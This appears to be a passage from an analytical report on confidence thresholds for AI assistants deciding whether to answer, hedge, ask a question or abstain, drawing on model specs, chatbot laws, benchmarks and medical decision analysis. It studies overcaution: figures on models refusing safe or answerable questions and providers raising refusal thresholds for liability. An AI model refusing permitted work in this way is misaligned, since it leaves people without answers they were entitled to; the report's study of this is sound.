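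This is a strong objection to how developers are likely to apply the combined rule. It is a stronger objection to the subject rule, which assumes that abstaining does no harm on any medical question and doesn't require developers to state that assumption. Developers could also measure this harm, though it would take effort. They could ask people who received a refusal what they did next, or track how often people reword the question and try again. For drafts close to the threshold, where answering and abstaining seem equally good, they could choose between the two at random and compare the outcomes. Follow-up would be incomplete, as it was for webPOISONCONTROL, but a rough estimate would be better than assuming by default that abstaining does no harm.

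### Liability and the provider's own threshold

The provider's losses also differ from the user's. If the user loses 9 from a wrong answer and 4 from silence, the best threshold for the user is 0.50. If a lawsuit and bad press add 40 to the provider's loss from an error, and the provider loses nothing by refusing, its threshold is 49/50, or 0.98, and it will withhold many answers that the user would want.

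OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. This is a normal goal for a company, but a refusal can serve it without helping the person who asked.

Liability is also useful, because without it a provider could ignore the harm its errors cause. Commercial pressure mostly favours answering, since customers leave an assistant that keeps refusing. The two pressures may partly cancel out, but nothing guarantees that they balance at the user's threshold. The objection is mainly about who chooses the numbers. If a provider had to write down its *L* and *C* for overdose questions, for example, an outsider could see whether it had set the harm of silence at zero, a choice that a blanket ban on medical advice hides.

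### What developers' rules require

The October 2025 Model Spec contained traces of rules based on confidence alone and potential harm alone, as well as one based on both. Its guideline on uncertainty came closest to weighing both. Under it, the assistant was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence the user's behaviour, taking account of how uncertain it was and what harm a wrong answer could do, from minor embarrassment to serious physical harm. OpenAI also ranked the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

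A ranking of outcomes can't set the confidence threshold for answering, because it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth 0.8 and no answer is worth 0. If a hedged wrong answer is worth −4, hedging is better than not answering only when confidence exceeds 0.83. If a hedged wrong answer is worth −0.4, the threshold falls to 0.33. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking. That ranking also places no answer above every wrong answer, which is incorrect whenever a wrong answer would leave the user no worse off than no answer.

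Other rules in the same document depended mainly on the subject. On legal, medical and financial questions, the assistant was to give information, leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, and add a short disclaimer or a recommendation to seek qualified help. OpenAI's example was a user who gets dizzy on standing up. Telling the user "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing) broke the rule. Naming it as the typical cause of such dizziness, listing what can bring it on and saying when to see a doctor complied. Flatly refusing to discuss whether to buy a company's shares also broke the rule. The assistant therefore had to hedge on these subjects even when it had every reason to be sure, but it did not have to abstain, as it would under a rule based purely on subject.

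The Spec was stricter about emergencies, telling the assistant to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if wrong, and to offer a disclaimer and generic advice instead. This condition depended only on how bad an error would be, not on how likely it was. OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone whose kitchen smells strongly of gas began by suggesting that they "might consider leaving the area". The assistant should simply tell the person to get out, because leaving is almost certainly right and does little harm if unnecessary, while a delay could be fatal. OpenAI's example of a bad reply told the user to unplug the stove, which could make a spark. Caution about such detailed instructions was sensible, but the rule didn't separate them from the safe instruction to leave.

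Elsewhere, OpenAI did judge replies by the stakes. It accepted a recommendation to consult professional guidance when a user in a video call asked how to use a chainsaw for the first time, but considered the same recommendation a violation when another user asked whether they were chopping vegetables correctly, because it amounted to a refusal to help.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences, and honesty includes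 being truthful about uncertainty. These values cover both parts of the combined rule, confidence and potential harm, but they come with no method for weighing one against another.

The revision also leans against needless caution. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A fuller comparison in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), describes five levels of rule. Nothing in a conversation can override the top level, while context alone can override the lowest. OpenAI wants as many rules as possible at the lowest level, to give users latitude and avoid overprotecting them. The article doesn't list the 2025 rules on uncertainty or regulated advice among the changes.

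These levels matter to the sailor because, in the 2025 text, users had the least say over the rules that would most affect someone with no other help. The guideline on uncertainty was at the lowest level, so a user could change how the assistant hedged by writing "I know you can't be sure, just give me your best guess". The rule on regulated advice was at a higher level, where a developer could lift it (for a hospital's own app, for example) but a user couldn't. The rule on immediate physical harm was at the top level.

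OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defends general deference to instructions by appeal to human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The 2026 Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The same objection could be made against an assistant that withholds an answer because it thinks the user can't handle a 30% chance of error. Mowshowitz considers the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. For a threshold rule, the difficult cases are those where confidence is close to the threshold, and a model can't learn where the threshold is from easy examples on either side.

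Under the new Spec, the model should also follow relevant professional norms, which could support either position. Those norms require a pharmacist to answer the question about tablets directly but a receptionist to refer it to someone else. OpenAI would have to decide which of the two the assistant resembles.

Anthropic gives its model Claude more explicit instructions to weigh consequences. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, lists factors for deciding whether a response is too harmful, including how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be and how much the response adds to what is freely available. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for all of them, which is the same method as averaging the consequences over students and parents. It also counts unhelpfulness as a drawback in itself, and wants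 Claude to give frank advice suited to the person's situation instead of being defensively cautious.

Anthropic accepts the main argument for a uniform rule, that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate than judgment, but it reserves strict rules for a few extreme dangers, such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties. One reason is that a model trained to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. If this conjecture about how training generalises is right, a rule for one subject could make a model worse at questions on other subjects.

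Usage policies, which bind customers, set different limits. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some news outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing health, but Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, replied that the model's behaviour hadn't changed. The policy still restricts advice by subject, since it applies whether or not the advice is correct. It also suits questions about children's doses poorly, because general information is less useful to the parent than a tailored answer and more likely to mislead.

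In the same year, OpenAI's training moved away from judging requests by type. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the older approach, in which a model learned to comply fully with requests it considered safe and refuse the rest. The new method scores the reply instead. A reply that breaks the safety policy loses reward, with a larger penalty for a more serious breach, while a safe reply earns reward for being helpful, even if it gives only part of what the user wanted. OpenAI's October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, still has a section on safe completions. The method mainly addresses misuse, and its penalty depends on how dangerous the content is, not on how likely it is to be false. It does remove one reason for blanket refusals, because a model no longer has to choose between complying fully and refusing outright.

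### Laws on advice from chatbots

Legislators have mostly written rules based on subject. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It exempts self-help and educational material that doesn't claim to be therapy. New York's Senate Bill 7263, as introduced in 2025, would make chatbot owners liable for substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice of a profession, such as medicine or law, if a person gave it. Users could sue for damages even if the owner had notified them that they were talking to a machine.

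The two designs affect the threshold differently. Suppose a provider cares about its users' costs exactly as they do, and also has to pay *D* whenever an answer is wrong. Its threshold becomes

(*L* + *D* − *C*) / (1 + *L* + *D*)

This always stays below 1, so a sufficiently confident assistant will still answer. With *L* = 9, *C* = 2 and *D* = 10, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.85. Now suppose that the provider instead pays an expected penalty *F* for every answer in the subject, right or wrong. The threshold becomes

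(*L* + *F* − *C*) / (1 + *L*)

With *F* = 1, the threshold is 0.80. Once *F* exceeds 1 + *C* (3 here), the threshold passes 1 and the provider should never answer, even if it is certain. A fine for practising without a licence works like *F*. A right to damages works mostly like *D*, because a user who received correct advice has usually lost nothing. However, legal costs and doubt about what counts as "substantive" advice add something to *F*.

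A legislature might still prefer the fixed penalty. Therapy goes on for months, its errors are hard to identify, and a client may never learn that the advice was bad, so liability for proven errors would do little to deter them. This argument for a fixed penalty is much weaker for questions with checkable answers, such as the maximum number of tablets to take or the date of a filing deadline. A law that covers both kinds of question gives providers a reason to withhold the answers they are most sure of.

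### Evidence on needless refusals

Research shows that teaching language models caution often makes them refuse needlessly. Wen and colleagues describe two studies from 2024 in which training on examples of abstention made models more conservative and increased wrongful refusals. In another study, adding a few safety examples to the training data reduced harmful responses without reducing general ability, but adding too many made the models overly defensive. Training on preferences between responses can correct the problem, or make it worse if the preferences favour abstention.

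*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) tested how models respond to 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. They do show that a system can refuse safe questions when it reacts to their apparent subject, since the word "kill" was enough to trigger many of the refusals.

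Such tests count refusals but don't measure how they affect people. The best evidence on those effects comes from people who tried to call a poison centre. In the 1990s, a large California county lost direct access to its centre for a time. Callers who thought they had an emergency were referred to 911, which could still reach the centre. For *The costs and outcomes of restricting public access to poison control centers* (1998), Phillips, Homan and colleagues surveyed 270 people who had tried to call about a child during the restriction and 279 who got through after it ended. On average, each blocked call cost society about $11 more than a call that got through, and cost those who pay for health care about $33 more.

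An average of $11 can include a few expensive cases among many harmless ones. The callers were also better placed than many users of an AI assistant, because the referral led to a staffed line with access to the same experts. A refusal probably costs more for someone whose referral leads to a closed office or a lawyer they can't afford. Since refusing had a measurable cost even with a good referral, zero is the wrong value of *C* for questions like these.

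## Who decides how bad an error is

The values of *L* and *C* in the examples so far are only illustrations. A deployed assistant needs real values, and research on harm can only partly determine them. Toxicologists can estimate how often a given dose of paracetamol injures a child's liver, but they can't measure how many unnecessary nights in hospital are worth accepting to prevent one such injury. Someone has to judge that, and the user, the company, a panel of experts and the wider public may all judge it differently.

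### Asking people for a number

Few people could say offhand that a wrong answer about a drug is 49 times as bad as a right one is good. Medical researchers get such figures by asking about trade-offs. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) describe asking a urologist how many men they would biopsy to find one with aggressive prostate cancer. A urologist who says "no more than ten" accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. On that view, a delayed cancer diagnosis is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, and a man should have a biopsy if his risk of aggressive cancer is at least 10%.

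A similar question would work for an assistant: "How many right answers would it take to make up for one wrong one, if the alternative were no answer at all?" Someone who says 19 wants a confidence threshold of 19/20, or 0.95. The question doesn't need to separate *L* from *C*, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one, as a derivation in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) confirms.

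Researchers have used several methods to ask people how they weigh one harm against another, often with patients who have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Anticoagulant drugs prevent many of these strokes but make bleeding more likely. In the Polish study *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk*, a doctor showed each patient a card numbered from 0 to 12 and asked how many major bleeds they would accept to prevent one major stroke. In a discrete-choice experiment, which is less direct, people choose between hypothetical treatments with different risks, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate the weights that best explain their choices. In best-worst scaling, people pick the most and least important items from short lists. Kılıckesmez, Aras and colleagues (2024) used this method with patients and cardiologists in Türkiye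 in *Physician and Patient Preferences for Oral Anticoagulation Therapy Decision Making*.

People differ widely in how many false alarms they would accept to save one life. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for a Canadian task force, describes an American survey of 479 people from 2000, in which 80% would accept 100 false alarms, 63% would accept 500, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. The method probably matters too. Participants in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, a discrete-choice experiment, accepted about 205 false alarms per life saved, compared with about 48 in an earlier study of breast screening. People may also not have a firm view about the difference between 500 and 10,000 false alarms. But method can't explain the spread within the American survey, because everyone answered the same questions.

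### UtilityBench: severity judged by language models

Nobody can run a survey for every question a general-purpose assistant might receive, so for UtilityBench, Lei and colleagues tried having other language models judge how bad an error would be. Half of the benchmark's 15,000 questions have a checkable answer and come from 17 existing datasets covering medicine, law, coding, general knowledge and other fields. The other half come from an earlier test called AbstentionBench, and a model should decline to answer them because they lack a vital fact or rest on a false premise.

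To estimate severity, the team drew 18,750 sets of four questions. Language models picked the question in each set where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on the answer. Two models from a pool of three (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiMo V2.5 Pro) judged each set. If they disagreed, the third also judged it. If there was still no majority, two models from a more expensive pool judged it too.

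The team then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns many comparisons into one scale. If one question's score is three times another's, the model predicts that judges will pick the first as worse three times in four. The team rescaled the scores so that the median question had *L* = 2 and used them as the penalties for errors. Lei and colleagues chose 2 because studies of decisions about money suggest that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. The penalties range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.12. The penalty is 14.56 for recommending a drug for a woman's hand tremors without a diagnosis, and 0.91 for guessing the body symmetry of an obscure species.

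As a check, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of comparisons for 1,500 of the questions. The students' ranking and the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical order. Differences in seriousness between datasets don't fully explain this agreement. When the team shuffled the models' scores within each dataset 9,999 times, no shuffle matched the students' ranking as well as the real scores did.

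A correct answer or a correct refusal scores 1, and a needless refusal scores −2. The overall score, UtilityAUC, is a model's average utility across every possible confidence cut-off, with responses below the cut-off counted as refusals. It runs from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). For the main comparison of 20 models, "confidence" meant only whether the model had answered or refused, because companies don't reveal their models' internal probabilities. Every model ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and was told to answer only if it had enough information and was confident.

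| Model | Answerable questions: right / wrong / refused (%) | Questions to decline: refused / answered (%) | UtilityAUC | Average error cost at which refusing everything does equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8 / 25.1 / 14.1 | 79.6 / 20.4 | 0.735 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0 / 22.3 / 2.7 | 62.4 / 37.6 | 0.730 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7 / 15.6 / 22.7 | 91.9 / 8.1 | 0.823 | 8.8 |

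GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right, against 61% for the older GPT-5, yet its utility was slightly lower. It rarely refused answerable questions, but it answered 38% of those it should have declined. Gemini 3.6 Flash was about as accurate as GPT-5 but had the highest score of all 20 models because it made far fewer errors. However, it refused nearly a quarter of the questions it could have answered, including a request for the definition of hearsay.

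The last column is calculated from the published percentages. A system that refused all 15,000 questions would earn 1 point on half of them and lose 2 on the other half, an average of −0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol beats that average only if its errors lose fewer than 3.9 points each on average, and the average penalty across the benchmark is 5.12. Unless its errors were mostly on questions with lower penalties, it would have scored higher by refusing everything. The same is true of GPT-5 by a smaller margin. UtilityAUC doesn't show this comparison because its zero point is the worst possible system, not one that always abstains.

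Switching on reasoning made models more accurate but less likely to refuse. With reasoning at its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 61% to 77%, while its correct refusals fell from 79% to 63%. Its utility still rose, from 0.699 to 0.732. For MiMo V2.5, accuracy rose from 60% to 74% and correct refusals fell from 82% to 58%, which lowered its utility from 0.748 to 0.691. Utility barely changed for the other two models Lei and colleagues tested this way. Reasoning therefore raised utility only when the benefit of the extra correct answers outweighed the harm of the extra errors.

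Instead of deciding how bad each error is, a developer can tell the model to consider the consequences itself. Lei and colleagues tested this by instructing four models to assess the harm of a wrong answer and be cautious when it was high. Three of them did worse than they had with the simpler instruction to answer only when confident. Qwen 3.7 Plus fell from 0.768 to 0.666, losing almost all the benefit of the simpler instruction. DeepSeek V4 Flash did a little better, rising from 0.727 to 0.749.

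### What the severity scores leave out

The most serious problem is that a Bradley–Terry score measures how consistently judges pick one error as worse than another, not how much worse it is. Almost everyone would agree that losing £110 is worse than losing £100, so the method could rate the first loss as much worse although they differ by only £10. Ratios of these scores are therefore weak grounds for saying that one error is seven times as harmful as another, which is the kind of ratio the threshold formula needs.

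Some of the severity scores also look odd. A wrong definition of hearsay scores 4.77, slightly worse than calling a named woman a prostitute on no evidence, which scores 4.41. The judges had to imagine a user relying on the answer, so they may have given too little weight to harm to the woman. The check with students can't settle this, because it tested only whether people and models rank questions similarly, not the sizes of the scores, and the students could have overlooked the same harm. Students are also an odd choice to represent parents, patients or defendants.

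The judges considered only the harm from errors. A right answer always earns 1 point and a needless refusal always loses 2, whether the question is about an overdose or a cocktail. For a user, the value of a right answer and the harm of a needless refusal should usually both rise with the stakes, as they do for the sailor with a sick crew mate. If the scores don't reflect this, the rule will require too much confidence on the questions where a right answer is worth most.

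Giving every refusal the same penalty makes more sense as a measure of a company's follow-up work than of the harm to the user. A support desk may well spend as long on a question about an overdose as on a less urgent one, but the caller with the overdose loses more while waiting. The ranking of models changes little for penalties between 0.5 and 4, and substantially only from 16 upwards, so choosing 2 instead of 3 hardly matters. But each penalty tested applied equally to all questions, so the test can't show what would happen if some refusals did more harm than others.

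The value of 2 also equals the median error cost, so for an answerable question of median severity the formula gives a threshold of 0, and the model should answer however unsure it is. It has reason to hold back only because half the benchmark is unanswerable. A model that couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones would need confidence of 0.50 to answer.

With a correlation of 0.71, these scores are good enough for rough sorting but much less suited to comparing questions whose scores differ only slightly. An assistant could use them to separate questions where an error might do serious harm from those where it would be a nuisance, and people could then set the penalty for errors in each group.

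### Decision curves: testing a range of costs

Medicine has a way to evaluate a rule without settling on one cost. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, calculates how much good a test or prediction model does at each threshold that a reasonable person might hold. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the formula for *n* patients:

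net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would treat a patient or investigate further. The fraction *t*/(1 − *t*) converts unnecessary treatments or investigations into the same units as diseases found. When *t* is 20%, the fraction is 1/4, so four unnecessary biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

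In an example from Vickers and colleagues' 2016 article, 25 of 100 men have aggressive prostate cancer. A blood marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with cancer. At a threshold of 10%, using the marker to choose whom to biopsy has a net benefit of 22% − 50% × 1/9, or 16.4%. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of 16.7%, so using the marker is slightly worse than biopsying everyone without a test. Above a threshold of about 11%, the marker becomes the better choice, because avoiding 25 unnecessary biopsies then outweighs missing three cancers.

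Plotting these values against *t* gives one curve for the marker, one for treating everyone, and a flat line at zero for treating no one. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) recommend a test if its curve is highest across the range of reasonable preferences. People who disagree about how bad each error is can then still agree on the decision. If the curves cross within that range, they at least know which disagreement affects the decision.

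Somebody still has to choose the range, but that is easier than choosing a single number. In the 2016 article, a urologist defends a range of 5% to 20% for prostate biopsy, giving reasons that a patient or another doctor could dispute. About 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and the urologist thinks the risk of cancer should exceed that. The urologist also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk of aggressive cancer were above 20%.

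For an assistant, true positives are the right answers it gives, and false positives are the wrong ones. Always answering corresponds to treating everyone, and always abstaining to treating no one, which has a net benefit of zero.

Suppose an assistant drafts answers to 1,000 questions about children's medicines, and pharmacists grade every draft. The assistant gives 500 drafts a confidence of 0.995, and 490 of these are right. Of the 200 drafts at 0.95, 184 are right. Of the 200 at 0.80, 150 are right, and of the 100 at 0.40, 30 are right. The net benefits below are in right answers per 1,000 questions, so a net benefit of 440 is as good as 440 right answers and no wrong ones.

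| Threshold, *t* | Right answers needed to offset one wrong answer | Gate: right / wrong answers given | Gate | Always answer | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 854 / 146 | 818 | 818 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 824 / 76 | 748 | 708 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 674 / 26 | 440 | −460 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 32.3 | 490 / 10 | 167 | −3,867 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 490 / 10 | −500 | −13,600 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.20, the gate blocks nothing. From 0.50 to 0.97, it beats both answering everything and answering nothing, so a parent who thinks one wrong answer cancels 9 right ones and a parent who thinks it cancels 32 should both want the gate. At 0.99, the gate is worse than answering nothing, because even the most confident answers are right only 98% of the time, which isn't enough for someone who thinks one wrong answer cancels 99 right ones.

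*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two checks that explain this pattern. For an assistant, the gate beats always abstaining if the share of released answers that are right is above *t*. It beats always answering if the share of withheld answers that would have been right is below *t*. A regulator could run both checks by grading samples of released and withheld drafts, without knowing how the model works.

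At high thresholds, a few errors can decide the result. If four of the 500 most confident answers had been wrong instead of ten, the gate's net benefit at 0.99 would have been +100. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg argue that a decision-maker should generally pick the option with the best expected result, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty, which seems wiser here, because a developer who deploys a gate based on a few lucky samples exposes many users to its errors.

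Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, built something close to a decision curve for language models. They reduce the payoffs for trusting or rejecting a right or wrong answer to a single threshold, then calculate a score called EURO at every threshold from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that six models assigned to their own answers scored 0.90 on average for thresholds below one-third, but only 0.54 for thresholds above two-thirds. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity raised the score at high thresholds to 0.80 but barely changed it at low ones. A developer who looked only at low-stakes uses, where the threshold is low, would therefore have seen almost no reason to improve the confidence estimates.

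EURO has the same weakness as UtilityAUC, because zero is the score of a system that gets every decision wrong. Subramani and colleagues show that an estimator with no information, which assigns 0.5 to every answer when half are right, averages 0.75. Net benefit is easier to interpret, because a value below zero means users would be better off if the system never answered.

A decision curve is useful only if its range of thresholds is connected to real harms. A single curve for all questions would combine questions about films with questions about overdoses, so a developer would need a separate curve for each kind of question, with a range that suits it. The guide *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends that researchers choose thresholds before the analysis, after discussion with clinical experts and groups of patients. If they chose afterwards, they could pick a range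 in which their model looked good.

### Whose judgment should count

Experts can disagree with the people they advise about how bad an error is. *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (2001) found that patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation cared more about avoiding strokes, and less about avoiding bleeds, than the doctors who treat the condition. In *Japanese Patients’ and Physicians’ Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, 152 patients and 164 doctors also weighed the risks differently, with the patients treating a disabling stroke as 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull. *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2015) reports wide variation among patients and among doctors, and concludes that doctors should tailor treatment to each patient's preferences.

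The gap may exist because doctors feel more responsible for a bleed caused by a drug they prescribed than for a stroke that the drug might have prevented. AI companies have a similar reason to worry more about wrong answers than about refusals.

Djulbegovic and colleagues show how much a patient's view of bleeding can change the level of clot risk at which treatment is worthwhile. In the trial they use, a blood thinner prevented 81.2% of recurrent clots and added a 4.8% risk of bleeding. For a patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot, the drug is worthwhile if the chance of another clot is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%.

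Suppose two people, each with a 3% chance of another clot, ask an assistant whether to stay on this drug. One would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and the other considers bleeds and clots equally bad. "Stay on it" is the right advice for the first person but not the second, although the medical facts are the same. Being surer of those facts wouldn't help the assistant choose. It could instead explain that, on these figures, the drug is worthwhile for someone who considers a clot at least twice as bad as a bleed.

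People can also want different confidence thresholds for a plain fact. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of the deadline for responding to a court claim. One user thinks a wrong date would cancel out four right ones, which implies a threshold of 80%. Another thinks it would cancel out 19, which implies 95%. The assistant should give the date to the first user and withhold it from the second, so no single threshold would suit both. Either user could tell the assistant what they want, but only if they know what is at stake. Someone who expects a small late fee may not realise that the court could decide the case without hearing them.

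This suggests that experts should estimate which outcomes follow a wrong answer or no answer, and how often, while the person who bears the consequences should decide how much each outcome matters. In medicine that person is usually the patient, but the patient's preferences aren't always safe to follow. The Polish study's title reports a link between low acceptance of bleeding and a higher risk of death, though this may be because frailer patients fear bleeding more.

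The user of an assistant isn't always the person at risk. The parent who asks about paracetamol is deciding for a daughter, and the parent's own willingness to accept bold guesses is a poor reason to expose her to them. Needless visits can also harm other people by slowing down an emergency department. The financial cost of not answering also depends on whose losses are counted. In the California study of blocked calls to a poison centre, health-care payers lost about three times as much per call as society as a whole.

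A panel that included clinicians, patients and parents could set the limits for questions like these. For children's medicines, it might decide that no reasonable parent would want a threshold below 0.90 or above 0.97. In the worked example, the gate beats both alternatives throughout that range, so the company could deploy it without settling the remaining disagreement. Adults asking about their own affairs could have a wider range and choose their own threshold within it. Most users would probably never change the default, so it is the most important number. The company shouldn't choose it alone, and should publish it with the panel's reasons so that a parent who thinks 0.90 is reckless can dispute the specific number and reasoning.

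## When hedging or asking a question beats both answering and abstaining

A single threshold, whoever sets it, gives the user either an answer or nothing, but many useful replies fall between the two. This report has so far counted a hedged answer as an answer, on the grounds that people act on it. But some readers don't act on a hedged answer, and others check it first. If enough readers do either, hedging has different payoffs from answering and should be included in the calculation as a third action.

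Take a question where a plain answer gains 1 if it is right and loses 19 if it is wrong, and where silence loses 0.5. With only those two actions, the assistant should answer above a confidence of 92.5%. Now add a hedged answer. It gains only 0.6 when right, because some readers don't trust it and others spend time checking. It loses only 4 when wrong, because most readers find the mistake or don't act. The expected values are:

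- plain answer: *p* − 19(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 19
- hedged answer: 0.6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 4.6*p* − 4
- abstaining: −0.5

Hedging beats abstaining when 4.6*p* − 4 is above −0.5, which happens when *p* is above 3.5/4.6, or 76%. A plain answer beats a hedged one when *p* is above 15/15.4, or 97%.

| Confidence | Plain answer | Hedged answer | Abstain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −5.00 | −0.78 | −0.50 | Abstain |
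| 85% | −2.00 | −0.09 | −0.50 | Hedge |
| 95% | 0.00 | +0.37 | −0.50 | Hedge |
| 99% | +0.80 | +0.55 | −0.50 | Answer plainly |

Hedging therefore replaces abstaining when a draft is between 76% and 92.5% likely to be right, and replaces a plain answer when it is between 92.5% and 97% likely to be right. Suppose a plain answer gains 1 when right and loses *L* when wrong, a hedged answer gains *g* when right and loses *h* when wrong, and abstaining loses *C*. The two thresholds for hedging are then (*h* − *C*)/(*g* + *h*) and (*L* − *h*)/(*L* − *h* + 1 − *g*), and hedging is sometimes the best action only if the first is lower than the second. Here, a hedge that gains 0.4 less than a plain answer when right must lose about 5 less when wrong.

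### What readers have to do for a hedge to work

The payoffs of 0.6 and −4 depend on a strong assumption about readers. Suppose everyone acts on a plain answer, and anyone who doesn't act on a hedged one is as well off as if the assistant had abstained. The payoffs then imply that 73% of readers act on the hedged answer when it is right, but only 19% when it is wrong. The hedged answer is worded the same in both cases, so readers can do this only by checking it or by knowing something themselves.

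If a hedge stops a random half of its readers from acting on the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong, its value is exactly halfway between that of answering and that of abstaining, so it can't be better than both.

The hedging band also disappears if readers ignore the hedge. The hedged answer then gains 1 when right and loses 19 when wrong, the same as a plain answer, and the single threshold of 92.5% between answering and abstaining returns. If half of readers ignore the hedge, the hedged answer gains 0.8 or loses 11.5 on average. It then beats abstaining only above 89% confidence, and its advantage over a plain answer is halved.

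### When a question or a search is worth its cost

An assistant can also try to find out more before it commits itself. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold. A test is worth its risks and costs only between the two, because its result can change what the doctor does only in that range.

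The malaria study from Burkina Faso by Bisoffi and colleagues shows when a nurse should test, treat or do neither. Counting deaths alone, they put the thresholds for testing and treating older patients in the rainy season at 3% and 60.9%. About 25% of these patients' fevers were due to malaria, so a nurse should test them. In the dry season the probability was just below the testing threshold of 1.8%, so the nurse should do neither. Young children in the rainy season had a probability of 63%, far above their treatment threshold of 3.2%, so the nurse should treat them without testing. A better test widens the range of probabilities in which testing is the best choice, and a more expensive one narrows it. When the team included money, a test for the older rainy-season patients was worth at most €0.64 but cost €0.71, so testing was no longer the best choice at any probability.

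Bisoffi and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which health workers treated patients for malaria even after a negative test. An assistant similarly disregards what it learns if it asks for a child's age, weight and symptoms and then tells every parent to see a doctor.

For an assistant, a clarifying question or a web search takes the place of the test. Take again the 20 kg seven-year-old in Sussex who has swallowed four paracetamol tablets, and suppose that the parent hasn't given their strength. She should go to hospital if they are 500 mg tablets, which put her above the local threshold of 75 mg/kg, but not if they are 250 mg ones. Let *q* be the probability that they are the stronger ones. Keeping her at home when she should go costs *M*, a needless visit costs *V*, asking costs *k* in time and effort, and the parent misreads the packet with probability *e*. The expected costs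 are:

- "stay home": *qM*
- "go now": (1 − *q*)*V*
- ask, then advise: *k* + *e*(*qM* + (1 − *q*)*V*)

Asking beats "stay home" when *q* is above (*k* + *eV*)/((1 − *e*)*M* + *eV*), and beats "go now" when *q* is below ((1 − *e*)*V* − *k*)/(*eM* + (1 − *e*)*V*). With *M* = 100 and *V* = 2, as in the chest pain example, the results are:

| Cost of asking, *k* | Packet misread | Ask when *q* is between |
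|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never | 0.1% and 95% |
| 0.1 | 2 times in 100 | 0.14% and 47% |
| 1 | 2 times in 100 | 1.1% and 24% |

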